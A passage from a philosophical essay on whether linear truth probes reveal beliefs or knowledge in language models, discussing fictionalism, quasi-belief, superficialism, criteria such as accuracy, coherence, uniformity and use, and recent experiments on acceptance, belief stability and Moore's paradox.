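He uses Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, which starts from children's games of make-believe, to explain how a metaphor can be useful in science. Suppose children are pretending that tree stumps are bears. If one shouts that there is a huge bear ahead, the others can infer that there is a large stump ahead. They learn something true from a false sentence because a rule of the game links what they should imagine to what is really there. Walton calls such rules principles of generation. Adults do the same when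 they describe Italy as a boot and say that Lecce is on the heel.

On Levy's account, biologists pretend that one part of the body is sending a message to another. The pretence draws attention to three real causal features. Influence runs in one direction, from the pancreas to the muscles. Changes at one end vary regularly with changes at the other, so more glucose in the blood leads the muscles to break down more of it. The pancreas and the muscle cells change a good deal, while the insulin molecules stay much the same. The description leaves out most of the chemistry in between, which makes the overall pattern easier to see.

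Biologists don't have to use this pretence. They could describe digestion as food sending signals to the gut, but they don't. Once they describe the control of glucose as communication, though, the facts determine which statements are correct. The sender is the pancreas rather than the adrenal gland, the signal is insulin, and the message is about glucose. The metaphor fits some cases less neatly. It is hard to identify a sender in the case of DNA, for example, and biologists more often describe DNA as a store of information.

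A similar pretence could work for probes if researchers stated its rule. The rule could be to imagine that a model believes a statement whenever the activation falls on the "true" side of a direction that later layers use in judging statements. Under this rule, "the model now believes that Chicago is in Canada" would be correct after some steering experiments, but not if the researcher had only found a direction that makes the model say "yes".

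The rule also limits what can be added to the story. Someone might pretend that the model in the logic experiment knows which conclusions are invalid. But to add that the model is hiding this knowledge, she would need some fact that corresponds to hiding, and a constant bias towards YES is a poor match. Readers who don't know the rule will probably fill in the rest of the story from what they know about people.

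*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) applies Walton's theory to the text chatbots produce, and treats that text as literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe. This claim is separate from fictionalism about internal states. One could hold that a chatbot's sentences are meaningful because they are in English, and still regard talk of its beliefs as pretence.

### Explaining how a mechanism works

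Levy's main argument against teleosemantics is that a selected function explains why something exists, whereas biologists usually speak of signals to explain how a mechanism works now. His example is morphogens, substances whose concentration varies across an embryo, so that cells develop differently depending on where they are. Biologists say that morphogens give cells "positional information". They test such a claim by removing the morphogen and seeing whether the body's axis forms abnormally, which doesn't require knowing what the morphogen did for the animal's ancestors. Levy adds that versions of teleosemantics designed for inheritance don't fit many other things that biologists call signals, such as hormones and the ions that pass between neighbouring cells.

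This describes interpretability research well. Marks and Tegmark, for example, shifted a model's activations and measured how its answers changed, without using the model's training history.

But the argument is about what scientists mean, and a state could have content that their explanations don't mention. Interpretability researchers also say that models have false beliefs, and causal control alone doesn't determine what would make a belief false. Levy could consistently reply that the falsehood is part of the pretence, but then the model makes mistakes only within the pretence.

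*Liberal Representationalism* (Artiga 2016) defends the opposite view, that many quite simple states literally represent things. Male sticklebacks, for example, attack objects with a red underside during the mating season. One mechanism in the fish has the function of producing a certain brain state when a red belly is present, and another has the function of responding to that state with aggression. A teleosemantic theory that treats the first mechanism as a sender and the second as a receiver counts the brain state as a representation. Artiga grants that scientists' usage does not settle the question, since they might use "represent" metaphorically, but thinks a good theory of representation can settle it.

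The philosopher Tyler Burge rejects this kind of conclusion for simple sensory states. He argues that calling such a state accurate or inaccurate adds nothing to the explanation if we already know what it responds to and what its biological function is. Researchers can reasonably ask whether describing truth directions as beliefs adds anything either. "The model believes that Chicago is in Canada" adds something to a report of correlations and steering effects only if it leads to further correct predictions, for instance about what the model will infer when asked which currency people use in Chicago.

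Sterner (2014), in *The Practical Value of Biological Information for Research*, objects that fictionalism treats all talk of semantic content as pretence before biologists can find out whether some living systems have such content and others don't. Sterner suggests that biologists collect and compare cases where a mechanism responds differently to different conditions and the organism benefits as a result, without assuming that the mechanism has semantic content. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* and the worm *C. elegans* both find food by alternating straight runs with turns, but only the worm uses neurons. If the worm represents the concentration of food and the bacterium doesn't, something in their mechanisms should explain the difference.

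The same approach suits language models, which contain a wide range of cases. A probe can easily read both a direction that merely detects "not" and the directions for the board in Othello-GPT, but the board directions are much better candidates for having content. Levy says only that a successful literal account seems unlikely, so his fictionalism is best taken as a default that evidence could overturn.

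### Swapping one name for another

Mark Twain was the pen name of Samuel Clemens, so if Ann met Twain, she met Clemens. But if she has never heard his real name, she may believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens wrote it. Philosophers call belief reports opaque, meaning that swapping two names for the same thing can turn a true report into a false one.

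Levy, following Alexander Rosenberg, observes that reports of biological information are often not opaque. Dextrose is another name for the glucose in our blood, so if insulin informs muscle cells that there is a lot of glucose, it seems equally correct to say that it informs them that there is a lot of dextrose. Levy takes this as a sign that biologists are not attributing full-blown content to the hormone.

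A researcher could turn this into an experiment on a language model by running "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" through the model and comparing the probe's outputs. She would also have to find out whether the model connects the two names, for example by asking it several questions about who Clemens was, because the meaning of each result depends on the answer.

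| Does the model connect the names? | Probe's outputs | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Similar | Very little, since someone who knows that Twain was Clemens believes both sentences |
| Yes | Different | The probe is responding to wording, or the model fails to use the connection here |
| No | Different | The state is opaque, as a belief would be, but so is a state that tracks familiar wording |
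| No | Similar | The probe may be ignoring the name, or the model may connect the names in a way that its answers don't reveal |

If the outputs are similar although the model doesn't seem to connect the names, she should try a third name. If the probe gives the same output for "Herman Melville wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", its output doesn't depend on which author is named. If it gives a low output for Melville and a high one for both Twain and Clemens, the model probably does connect the two names.

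Any capable model has been trained on text that identifies Twain as Clemens, so an informative test needs invented people. The researcher could fine-tune a model on texts in which Edith Varley writes a novel called *The Salt Road*, and on other texts about a Joan Marsh, without revealing that they are the same woman. Suppose the probe then gives 0.92 for "Edith Varley wrote *The Salt Road*" and 0.40 for "Joan Marsh wrote *The Salt Road*". The researcher then adds a sentence to the prompt saying that Joan Marsh is Varley's real name. If the probe measures something like a belief, the 0.40 should rise towards 0.92, while the score for "Joan Marsh wrote *Moby-Dick*" should stay low. A sentence that identifies Marsh with somebody else should not have the same effect. This control matters because Schouten and colleagues found that random characters could move a probe's output about as far as a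 relevant premise did.

Even a perfect result would leave a deflationary explanation open. The added sentence also makes "Joan Marsh wrote *The Salt Road*" more likely as text, so a direction that tracks likely wording could behave the same way. A language model can also show opacity more easily than a cell can, because it receives names as input and can treat two names differently. Insulin levels depend on the glucose itself, whatever anyone calls it. The test can therefore count against a belief reading but cannot establish one.

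It also conflicts with another reasonable requirement, from Herrmann and Levinstein, that rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief a probe extracts. Whether swapping the names changes the meaning depends on what a proposition is, and Chalmers describes two common views. If propositions are built out of concepts, the Twain sentence and the Clemens sentence can express different propositions, and a difference in the probe's output is acceptable. If a proposition is the set of possible situations in which it is true, the two sentences express the same one, because any situation in which Twain wrote the book is one in which Clemens did. On that view, the difference looks like an inconsistency in the model or a fault in the probe. Researchers should choose a view before they run the test, because otherwise they can explain any result by picking the view that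 fits it.

### Hedged words and their effects on readers

Levy's remaining evidence is how biologists write. A leading cell biology textbook says that a stretch of DNA in the fly embryo "can be said to *interpret*" a signal (italics in the original). Levy thinks such hedges suggest a metaphor.

Interpretability papers hedge too, for instance by putting "knows" in quotation marks, though their titles often make the claim without a hedge. But a hedge can express doubt rather than pretence. Someone who writes that a model "knows" an answer may be unsure whether it does, whereas someone who pretends that a stump is a bear knows that it isn't. So the hedges show at most that many authors don't want to commit to the literal reading.

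The choice of words may nevertheless affect how scientists think. Griffiths, in *The Fearless Vampire Conservator* (2006), argues that describing genes as instructions leads people to overlook context. A light switch is no longer a light switch if you rewire it to a fan, but an instruction keeps its meaning even when nobody obeys it. If biologists describe a gene as an instruction to be intelligent, an environment in which it has a different effect seems to interfere with the gene's message, even though the gene's effect always depended on the environment.

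Griffiths and Karola Stotz collected some relevant evidence in 1999 by surveying 81 Australian biologists with doctorates. They asked the biologists to choose among five short definitions of a gene. Developmental biologists were much less likely to choose "a carrier of heritable information" than biochemists and molecular geneticists were. They also asked the biologists whether two DNA sequences were the same gene. Facts about the context that affects a gene's products influenced the developmental biologists' answers but not those of molecular biologists without experience in development.

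This is weak evidence that the metaphor does harm. The survey compared groups with different training, and people who study embryos have reason to care about context whatever words they use. Griffiths accepts that the survey cannot show whether the informational view of genes causes the neglect of context, results from it, or shares a deeper cause with it.

Levy replies that the danger comes from taking the metaphor literally. Physicists sometimes say that a particle doesn't know where it came from, and nobody draws conclusions about the particle's mind. If biologists were clear that genetic messages are fictional, they would be less tempted by bad inferences. But Levy also thinks that biologists usually don't notice this metaphor, and that this can be useful because it lets them concentrate on what the metaphor reveals. Biologists who don't notice the metaphor can't guard against bad inferences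 by remembering that it is fictional.

Language models seem a riskier case than particles, because they produce fluent text and many people already wonder whether they have minds. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more like humans than they are. Griffiths's worry about context also applies. Someone who calls a direction "the model's belief" may expect it to work wherever the model has beliefs, yet Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the direction. "The direction that separates true from false city statements at layer 12" is clumsier, but it specifies what has to stay the same.

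### Beliefs with a prefix or an asterisk

Some philosophers would rather define a new term than defend talk of belief or treat it as a fiction. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the models we talk to as having "quasi-beliefs". A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that interpretivists define belief itself this way, whereas Chalmers is only defining a new word. Congdon finds the word useful because it lets us talk about what a model seems to believe without ascribing human beliefs to it.

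Claims about quasi-beliefs can be literally true, so they are closer to Sarkar's approach than to Levy's. But quasi-beliefs depend on behaviour, so these claims don't describe what a probe detects. The model in the logic experiment answered YES to every problem. If its answers are the behaviour that counts, there is no basis for saying it quasi-believed that the spoiled conclusions were invalid, even though a probe could identify most of them. The term is therefore least helpful when the probe's result conflicts with the model's answer.

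Chalmers's "generalized propositional attitudes" suit probes better. These are states that represent something or aim at something but need not be mental. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70. Researchers can look for such states in a model without first deciding whether it has a mind, though they still have to say what counts as one.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, gives behaviour an even larger role. Superficialism is the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface, not on the brain or the details of the mechanism. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, think less of a friend's taste for buying them, and feel revulsion at the sight of them. On this view, two creatures with the same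 dispositions have the same belief, however different they are inside. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits, since being an extravert means acting and feeling in certain ways, not having a particular kind of brain.

Schwitzgebel counts conscious feelings among the dispositions that make up belief, so he thinks a system without consciousness could be at most an in-between case of a believer. For such systems he defines "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it where relevant, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions, and remains stable in all this unless it meets contrary evidence. In March 2025 he judged that models met this standard for common knowledge but not generally. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that the element two places to the right of manganese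 was iron, then ended the same answer by saying it was cobalt. Later models may well do better by the same standard.

Schwitzgebel expects people to stop qualifying their talk of AI belief with an asterisk. Suppose a nursing robot stores pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. When the robot returns to the drawer, the easiest explanation is that it believes the pills are still there. If people talk this way for long enough, the ordinary meaning of "believe" may change to fit, and "the model believes this" could become literally true without any change in the model.

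Schwitzgebel thinks Krzysztof Posłajko, whose book *Unreal Beliefs* appeared in 2024, should welcome this. According to Posłajko, the ordinary concept of belief requires stored internal states that cause our behaviour. If no such states exist as a real kind of thing, the concept is misleading and needs revision, although belief reports can still be true and useful. Schwitzgebel replies that the ordinary concept has several strands, and that saying someone acted because of a belief doesn't commit us to a stored inner cause, just as "the glass broke because it was fragile" doesn't identify one. He therefore sees little difference between the two views, though Posłajko mentions artificial systems only in passing.

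The disagreement affects how much a probe could show. If Posłajko is right about the ordinary concept, researchers who use probes are at least looking for the right kind of thing, a stored state that causes behaviour, and they might find it more easily in a model than neuroscientists could in a person. If belief is superficial, a probe can provide evidence about what a model is disposed to do, but the dispositions determine what the model believes when the two conflict. On that view, a direction in the model's activations that perfectly separated true statements from false ones would not be a belief if it made no difference to what the model says, infers or does.

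Herrmann and Levinstein take a middle position. They ask whether any internal state of a model can "fruitfully play the role of belief", which depends both on what the state does in the model and on how useful it is to us. They add that if no state does this well, describing models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful. This standard is sensible for choosing a research vocabulary, but it has an odd consequence as an account of literal belief. On their view, a state that did everything a belief does would not qualify if we could not measure or interpret it, so it might become a belief when somebody invented a better probe. Only the part of the standard about the state's role in the model bears on literal truth.

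### The same arguments applied to people

One objection is that this argument also applies to people. We attribute beliefs to other people because doing so helps us predict them, and some philosophers draw a deflationary conclusion from this. Schwitzgebel cites Adam Toon (*Mind as Metaphor*, 2023) as a fictionalist about belief. If human beliefs are fictions too, it seems unfair to single out language models.

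Levy's argument about mechanisms also applies to people. "She took an umbrella because she believed it was raining" explains her action by her state at the time, and we can say it without thinking about human evolution. If that made a belief report fictional, nearly every report of a human belief would be fictional. So this argument shows only that speakers usually don't mean to talk about selected functions. His other arguments distinguish people from hormones. Replacing a name in a report of a human belief with another name for the same thing can make the report false, and people don't normally say that someone "can be said to believe" that it is raining.

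Superficialism denies that beliefs need a special inner structure, but it accepts that people have beliefs because they clearly have the relevant dispositions. This makes literal belief easier for a language model to attain, since the model needs only the right pattern of dispositions and, on Schwitzgebel's own view, consciousness.

Someone who accepts fictionalism about all minds can still ask whether a belief report is as well supported for a model as it is for a person. If we are told that an engineer believes a bridge is safe, we expect her to walk across it, let her children do so, defend her view if a colleague doubts it, and be shocked if the bridge collapses. Suppose instead that a probe classifies "This bridge is safe" as true, and researchers have shown only that the direction it uses affects which of two words the model writes next. We can predict the word, but we have no comparable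 grounds for predicting what the model would do if someone asked it to route traffic over the bridge.

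## What turns a state with content into a belief or knowledge

Even a complete account of what an activation is about would leave open whether it is a belief, because states that aren't beliefs can have the same content as ones that are. A map can mark a bridge as closed, a planner can suppose that it is closed to work out how long the detour would be, and a driver can believe that it is closed. Only the driver turns round as a result. If the bridge is open, the map and the driver are wrong, but the planner has made no mistake.

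A language model can also represent a content separately from its status as something believed or something real. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" and asked about either Anna or the cup. They trace the correct answers to two mechanisms. One holds a value, such as a colour, in the same form whether it is what Anna believes or what is real. The other selects the value that answers the question. When they moved the held value from one kind of question to the other, it shifted the model's readout 87% to 95% of the way, in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A probe on that value could therefore read "blue" without showing whether the cup is blue or Anna only thinks so. The experiment tested beliefs that a model attributes to a character,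 but a probe for the model's own beliefs could have the same problem.

### Attitudes as well as contents

Chalmers uses "propositional interpretability" to mean explaining an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a bridge is closed or wanting it to be closed. Finding which concepts are active in the system is a more modest aim. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or one not to.

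His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. At one moment, the log for a scheduling assistant might record that it believes the large meeting room is booked, gives a 30% chance to the room becoming free by noon, wants everyone to be able to attend, and is supposing that the meeting moves to Friday. A truth probe could at best assign a number to each of these propositions, without distinguishing the goal from the supposition.

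Chalmers traces the project to radical interpretation, a philosophical programme of the 1970s. Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out what a stranger believes, wants and means from behaviour alone. David Lewis let the interpreter know every physical fact about the stranger. Researchers who study language models are nearly in the position of Lewis's interpreter, but they still need a rule for inferring beliefs from weights and activations.

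### Four criteria

Experimenters can measure a person's degree of belief by paying for honest reports. They ask for the probability x that a statement is true, then pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone whose actual degree of belief is p expects to receive

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

The slope of this expression as x changes is 2(p − x), so her expected payoff is highest when she reports x = p. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the method fails with a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. They therefore look for beliefs inside the model and propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

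Accuracy requires that a probe's readings of the state be mostly right on statements where researchers expect the model to have true beliefs. We attribute beliefs partly to explain success, and false beliefs would rarely explain it. Davidson similarly held that someone interpreting an unknown language starts by assuming the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether there are chairs in the room, but not about harder ones, such as monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on misleading text could have reasonable but false beliefs, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Accuracy isn't enough by itself, since the probes that failed on negated sentences had passed this test on sentences without negation.

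Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was a French author", the laws of probability require it to give the claim that both are true a reading between 0.7 and 0.8. It should also give the same reading to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, a probe could be perfectly coherent while tracking what is true in a carefully plotted novel.

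Uniformity requires one way of decoding the state to work across subjects. If the same direction meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers, the probe would fail. This criterion matters because the method would be most useful on questions whose answers researchers don't know, but they have to develop it on questions whose answers they do know. But a direction that tracks what people commonly say could be just as uniform as one that tracks truth. Failing the test is also weak evidence against belief. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model that tracked truth in different ways for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense, even without a single representation of truth. They add that better methods could reveal a pattern in what now looks scattered.

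Use requires the model to rely on the state, in the way suited to a belief, when it produces output. In one of their examples, someone who is going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should become more likely to recommend the newspaper. This tests more than whether the model will call the statement true. But beliefs have no fixed effects on behaviour. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs, but they would behave quite differently. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) adopts a definition that allows for this, in which a belief is an informational state that is separate from any motive and can combine with different ones. Use is not sufficient for belief either, because goals and suppositions also affect output.

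### A test of all four

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four criteria together. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the activations of language models and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour, which counts towards use. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that stayed consistent across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence with calibrated probes and by testing probes trained on one dataset on another, and found it only moderate. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging.

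This is better evidence than success on any one criterion, because a rival that passes one test may fail another. What is true in a novel is coherent, for instance, but would do badly on accuracy. The result for uniformity is the weakest. A probe trained on many subjects at once is likely to find a direction that separates all the examples, as the probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their datasets did, even if the model does not use that direction in every subject.

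It is harder to say how much the moderate result for coherence matters. People are not perfectly coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make talk of belief fruitful, without specifying a level. Mendozza and Søgaard present their findings as support for attributing beliefs to the models on certain philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists identify a belief by what causes it and what it causes. A philosopher who thinks belief also requires consciousness could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

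### Accepting without believing

A lawyer may proceed in court on the basis that her client is innocent without believing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probing methods can't rule out that models accept things without believing them. Like beliefs, acceptances guide what a system does, can be about any subject, and have to be somewhat coherent, since the lawyer can't argue both that her client was abroad and that he acted in self-defence. Accuracy doesn't do much to distinguish them either, because what someone accepts and what she believes will nearly always agree on the uncontroversial statements in a test set.

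Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, from acceptance, which also depends on what is at stake. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent when arguing in court, but not when deciding whether to leave her children with the client.

Friedman and Duede raise a further possibility that makes the uniformity requirement harder to apply. On fragmentation theories, such as the one Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo defend, different contexts can bring out different beliefs in the same person. For example, someone may be able to dial a friend's number on a keypad but not recite it. If minds work this way, a reading that changes with context might come from a fragmented believer rather than from something that accepts a claim without believing it. Requiring uniformity would then wrongly exclude fragmented believers.

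They conclude that researchers should start from behaviour in a wide variety of settings and supplement it with internal methods. The objection is strong against the usual test set of labelled sentences but weaker against probing in general, because a researcher could vary the context and probe the model each time. Friedman and Duede accept that designing suitable data for this would be a research task in itself.

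### Varying the evidence and the stakes separately

Suppose that a model has to decide whether to restart a pump. Restarting is safe if a certain valve is closed, and the model can pay 1 unit to have somebody check. If it restarts the pump while the valve is open, it loses L units. With a degree of belief p that the valve is closed, it should restart without a check only if the expected loss is smaller than the cost of checking:

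(1 − p) · L < 1, or p > 1 − 1/L

The model should restart when p is above 0.8 if L is 5, and when p is above 0.99 if L is 100. The researcher also varies the evidence. A recent sensor reading makes it reasonable to be 90% sure that the valve is closed, while an old note supports only 60%. She then runs a truth probe on "The valve is closed".

| Evidence | Loss if the valve is open | Best action | Reading if the state is a belief | Reading if the state is an acceptance |
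|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 5 | Restart | 0.9 | High |
| Sensor | 100 | Check | 0.9 | Low |
| Old note | 5 | Check | 0.6 | Low |
| Old note | 100 | Check | 0.6 | Low |

The two rows with the sensor reading matter most. A sensible believer changes her action there but not her mind, so only the probe's reading can settle the matter. The description of the loss has to come before the sentence about the valve, because information in the model flows only from earlier text to later text. To control for alarming language, the researcher could attach the loss of 100 to a different valve, unrelated to this pump. If the probe's reading falls as much as before, it is responding to talk of disaster rather than to what the model stands to lose by being wrong.

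Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment, reported in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They asked Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions the models could normally answer, and added a false suggestion. Some prompts attributed the suggestion to the Encyclopaedia Britannica or to an anonymous Reddit post, which varies the evidence. Others instructed the model to treat the user as authoritative or to trust its own knowledge, which gives it a practical reason to answer one way but no information about the facts.

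To see which answer dominated while the model reasoned, they copied activations from its reasoning into a separate run on the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", replacing those at x. They then checked whether the resulting text mentioned the answer. An answer's dominance is the share of layers and token positions from which they could recover it. If "Paris" could be recovered from 30% of them and "New York" from 20%, Paris would lead by 10 percentage points. The manipulations shifted dominance systematically, and dominance predicted the final answer. Amplifying one of the competing answers inside the model steered the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

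The design separates evidence from instructions, which most probing studies don't. A belief should depend on whether the source is an encyclopaedia or a Reddit post, but it shouldn't change merely because someone orders the model to defer. Yalon and colleagues, however, define beliefs as representations of concepts that emerge in response to the input, so they count a shift caused by either evidence or instructions as a change of belief. Paris is also a concept, not a proposition, so its dominance might mean that the model takes Paris to be the answer, or that it is considering Paris at length before rejecting it. Averaging over the whole text reduces the effect of passing mentions, but it doesn't show which of these the model is doing.

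### Inferring a belief from behaviour

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether supposing that a model has a degree of belief helps to predict what it does, without examining its activations. They gave nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three subjects: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average. For each case, they used three prompts to ask how likely the event was, each in a different format, and 13 to ask for a decision.

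Twelve of the decisions came in three framings. The model might be told to act if the probability is above some threshold, that missing a case costs r times as much as a false alarm, or that it can make a bet that gains r points if the event occurs and loses 1 point if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking when p · r > 1 − p, or p > 1/(r + 1). With r set to 2, 4, 9 and 19, the thresholds are 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. So a model that gives a patient a 30% chance of kidney disease should decline to act at r = 2 and act at the other three values in all three framings, and that one probability would account for all 12 decisions.

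Smolin and Wilder inferred that number, z, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. They assumed that the chance of acting rises with z according to

logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(z) = log[z / (1 − z)]. The constants α and β set how readily the model acts on a given prompt and how sharply its choices depend on z. This restriction is essential, because with a flexible enough formula a single number could encode any behaviour at all. In the most capable models, z reconstructed the answers across the 16 prompts with an AUROC above 0.90. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. The weakest models did much worse.

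The formula's predictions also held for a framing or a subject that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it, at least in the most capable models. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often required better odds before acting when the prompt presented the choice as a bet. The strongest models mostly didn't, and they acted at close to the thresholds the instructions implied.

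This last result bears on acceptance. The penalty for a mistake differed from prompt to prompt, so if a model's estimate had changed with the penalty, its thresholds would have moved away from the correct ones. But the penalties were only points or hypothetical, and a model might treat a real flood differently.

A clock is predictable, so predictability alone would not justify saying that a system has beliefs. In a blog post, Wilder argues that the predictions have to run through an interpretable process, in which the system acts roughly as a rational agent with those beliefs would. The restrictions on the formula are meant to ensure this. If having a belief consists in being predictable in this way, the results come close to showing that capable models have beliefs about these cases. Smolin and Wilder claim only that "belief" is a useful description, and accept that a sceptic could grant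 every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

The results don't identify any activation as the belief. Each of the 16 answers comes from a separate prompt, and an observer fits the number z to them afterwards. One model might compute a probability early on and use it in every decision, while another might process the evidence differently each time and still reach compatible answers. If the two models gave the same answers, they would have the same z, but only the first would contain a single state for a probe to find. The method is still useful for testing probes, because a probe whose readings failed to match z would be a poor candidate for a belief detector.

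Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case five times and sampled several estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates depended on which reasoning came before. So z depends partly on the model and partly on the text it has just written.

### How well a belief holds up

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs have to stay stable over time. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure a related property, how well support for a claim holds up alongside the other claims a model doesn't reject. A model may be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. But if it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its view about Oslo is more fragile.

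They use a probe with three outputs, "true", "false" and "neither", and treat these as belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. For a believed statement P, stability is

γ(P) = (number of statements x with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

where x ranges over all the other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classes as beliefs. To estimate Pr(P | x), they run a probe on a sentence of the form "Given x, P". If P stays above the threshold for 176 out of 200 other statements, its stability is 0.88.

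Dies and colleagues found that this was the typical figure for statements about the locations of cities, across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It was 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical facts. A statement's probability explained less than half the variation in its stability. They then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones changed more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. So stability predicts something about the models' behaviour that a single reading from a truth probe does not.

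Dies and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities they had measured separately for P, for x and for "Given x, P" were consistent with one another. They rarely were exactly, but the typical adjustment needed to make them consistent was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. This result is more favourable to coherence than Mendozza and Søgaard's, but it covers only pairs of statements and conditionals built from them. Dies and colleagues also trained the probe for conditionals on labels that already followed a logical theory of how conditionals behave, so some of the consistency may come from the probe.

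High stability doesn't show that a state is a belief. A stock phrase that a model repeats regardless of what comes before it would also be very stable. A belief should also change in response to good evidence against it, so it matters that the measure covers only claims the model hasn't rejected.

### Saying it and believing it

In people, sincere assertion is the most familiar sign of belief. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, so the second half contradicts what the first half conveys. The absurdity goes away if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

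*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 200 sentences of this kind. The models generally rated them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. When the story was changed so that the speaker, Robin, was reading from a worksheet, the share of Moore's sentences that models accepted rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and by 40 with it off. The same change raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points. The models' judgements therefore depended on what Robin was doing as well as on the words.

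Zheng and colleagues then asked the models which sentences a speaker could say in various situations and, separately, which situations a speaker could be in, given what she says. When choosing sentences, the models followed the speaker's belief. If the evidence showed that it was raining but she believed that it wasn't, they had her say only that it wasn't raining. When choosing situations, they judged that the same person might say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". These answers are inconsistent, and reasoning made such inconsistencies more frequent. The models' written reasoning suggests that this happened because many of them recalled Moore's paradox and applied a rule about it. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces.

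Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. The experiment concerns Robin's assertions, so it doesn't show that a model's own assertions fail to express beliefs. But it weakens one argument that they do express beliefs, because a model can produce correct statements about how assertion depends on belief by reproducing what philosophers have written.

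### What knowledge adds

A true belief doesn't count as knowledge if it's true only by luck. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time but doesn't know what time it is.

Machine-learning researchers often use "knowledge" for something weaker than belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* refers to beliefs "of" models and knowledge "in" them, much as we say there is knowledge in an encyclopaedia. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, similarly thinks it reasonable to mention the knowledge encoded in a bare language model, but misleading to speak of the beliefs of something so passive. A probe can come close to establishing that a model "knows" something in the sense that the information is encoded somewhere in it. To establish that the model knows it in the sense we apply to people, the probe has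 to show everything that belief requires and whatever else knowledge requires.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that probes on a forecasting model's activations gave much better calibrated probabilities than the model's own forecasts. Good calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But a well-calibrated 70% is not knowledge that the event will happen. The result also doesn't show that the model had the better estimate and withheld it, because fitting a probe can correct a constant overconfidence in the output.

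The model in the logic experiment answered YES to every problem, so it was right by luck whenever the conclusion followed. It would have answered YES even if the conclusion had not followed, so none of its correct answers shows knowledge. A probe's reading can also be right by luck if its direction tracks what people commonly say, since it would mark a widely accepted statement as "true" even if everybody were mistaken.

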